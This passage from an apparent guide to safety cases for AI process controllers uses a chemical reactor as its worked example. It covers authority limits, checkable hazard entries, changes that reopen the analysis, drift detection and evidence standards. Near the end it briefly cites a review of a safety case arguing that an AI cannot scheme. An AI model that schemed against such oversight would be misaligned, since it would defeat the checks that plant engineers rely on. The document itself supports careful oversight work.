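| Authority | The controller may open the coolant valve between 30% and 100% and set the feed rate from 0 to 1 kg a second. It cannot write to the alarm or the trip. | Accepted, with the access test attached |
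| Modes | Shadow running, direct control and handover. Conventional control runs the reactor during start-up, shutdown, cleaning and trip tests. | Accepted |
| Operating domain | Steady production between 140 °C and 157 °C, with laboratory-tested feed | Query: define "steady" as a rate of change that the monitor can measure |
| Connections | Readings leave through a data diode. New models enter through one workstation after the plant has tested them. The supplier has no remote access. | Accepted |
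| People | Operators, technicians, managers, purchasing staff and the supplier's retraining team | Accepted |
| Assumptions | Coolant arrives below 25 °C; the utilities manager checks a continuous reading. Inhibitor stays within the tested range; the laboratory manager checks every delivery. | Query: what happens if the coolant reading fails? |

### A hazard entry that a reviewer can check

The next table compares two hazard entries for the same accident, in which high-inhibitor feed builds up and then reacts all at once.

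| Part | Weak entry | Reviewer's mark on it | Sound entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Controller fault | This is a cause. What dangerous state is the plant in? | The vessel holds more than 300 kg of unreacted feed |
| Mode | Blank | Which mode? | Direct control |
| Cause | AI error | Too vague to test | High-inhibitor feed makes the reactor cool, and the controller reduces the coolant. A low sensor reading makes this worse. |
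| Consequence | High temperature | What harm follows? | The vessel bursts even though the alarm, trip and relief valve all work |
| Safeguards | Alarm, operator, trip, relief valve | None of these prevents the build-up | A laboratory test that keeps the feed valve locked until the batch passes; a fixed heat balance in the safety instrumented system that shuts off the feed at an estimated 200 kg |
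| Evidence | Supplier's tests | Which tests, and of which version? | Dated tests of the laboratory method, the heat balance and the valve |
| Action | Monitor performance | Who will do this, and when is it finished? | The process safety engineer adds high-inhibitor batches to the simulator tests before direct control begins |

The sound entry also includes numbers a reviewer can check. Suppose the heat balance can be wrong by 50 kg, and another 14 kg can enter before the valve closes. The vessel then holds at most 264 kg, which is within the limit. If a dangerous batch arrives once in 25 years and each safeguard fails on one demand in a hundred, the vessel bursts 4 times in a million years, which equals the company's target.

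A careful reviewer would still find two problems. First, the overheating accident in the original calculation already uses the full 4 in a million, so if the target applies to the vessel as a whole, the two accidents together come to twice the target. Second, the safeguards may share a cause of failure. The heat balance depends on a figure for how much heat each kilogram of feed should release, and if the same laboratory supplies that figure, one mistake there could defeat both safeguards.

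So the sound entry also goes back to the plant for more work, but the engineers now know what to fix. They couldn't tell that from the weak entry, because almost all of it was too vague to be proved wrong.

### Changes that reopen the analysis

A change to the AI or the plant can make part of the case out of date. ONR does not think that every change needs a complete revalidation. It recommends a proportionate assessment of whether the change affects the system's inputs, the quality of its data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. For the reactor, that could work as follows:

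| Change | What the plant has to reopen | What may still stand |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | Model tests, operating domain, rate and speed of upsets | Relief valve sizing, analysis of the worst valve positions |
| Technicians fit a new type of sensor | Every hazard entry that uses the reading, checks for shared sensors, model tests with the new noise and delay | Hazards that do not involve the reading |
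| The plant buys feed from a new source | Reaction chemistry, operating domain, heat balance, relief valve sizing | Tests of network access |
| The AI gains control of another valve | Boundary, modes, worst valve positions, operator response | Hardware tests of the trip, if the valve does not affect it |
| The company installs the AI at another site | The whole case, starting with the training data | Methods and general lessons |

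The two British sandboxes differ slightly on the last row. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency reported that a company moving an AI to a new operation or phase should assume that its training data are no longer adequate. The 2026 participants also wanted revalidation, but thought that lessons from the first use could make the second quicker. Both positions are reasonable, provided that the company assumes the data are inadequate until it has evidence otherwise, because two reactors with the same drawings may have different feed, sensors and operators.

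A supplier can also retrain a model faster than the plant can collect evidence about it. The 29 operator drills would take about three years, and a supplier who retrained the model every three months would release about a dozen versions in that time. The plant would have to show that each version left the speed and appearance of upsets unchanged, or start the drills again. Britain's major hazard regulations require sites to review their safety reports at least every five years, by which time this supplier would have released 20 versions.

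Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, such as a motor ageing or a gradual shift in the feed. Periodic reviews may miss these changes, and Chambers warns that reviews triggered by particular events may miss them too. Drift detection can help. The DeepMind reviewers suggest that a safety case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The reactor's case could require the plant to switch off the learned controller if the daily peak exceeds 160 °C on more than ten days in a year. Under the earlier illustrative distribution, an unchanged reactor would exceed this ten-day limit in well under 1% of years. If its average daily peak had risen by 2 °C, it would exceed the limit in about two years out of three.

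### How much evidence is enough

Reviewers agree more about what to ask than about which answers to accept. They disagree, for example, about whether the AI needs a failure probability. The 2023 participants found AI's reliability hard to substantiate and suggested judging its performance by other means, such as whether it meets functional requirements. That could suit the sludge adviser, whose users make the final decision. It is not enough for a build-up detector that is to be included in the reactor's calculation, because the plant has to give the detector a failure probability there.

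Another question is whether a plant may gather some of the evidence after installation. ONR sees value in starting with strict controls and relaxing those that prove unnecessary, as long as the system can fail safely. This could work well for waste sorting. If people kept checking everything, 2,995 relevant items without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the AI overlooks fewer than one in a thousand, and a busy site might handle that many within weeks. Dangerous build-ups in the reactor are too rare for this approach, so most of the evidence about them has to come from simulation and from safeguards that engineers can test directly.

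The DeepMind reviewers are stricter about behavioural tests. They argue that if nobody can inspect a model's workings, tests alone cannot support a decision with very serious consequences, and they also want evidence about the developer's processes and organisation. Similarly, Nuclear News reports that the Nuclear Energy Agency's participants thought being able to explain the AI's output was insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences. ONR is somewhat more hopeful, and sees signs that suitable design of the whole system could make an adequate safety demonstration possible in some applications.

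Reviewers also differ in how they treat unresolved doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* holds that a developer cannot accept the remaining risk while specific objections to the argument are unanswered. ONR allows some extra uncertainty when a technology is new, if the site keeps the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, perhaps with additional protection during early operation. The stricter rule seems right for any doubt about whether the reactor can burst. If the doubt is about how many false alarms a new detector will raise, a supervised trial is probably the quickest way to resolve it.
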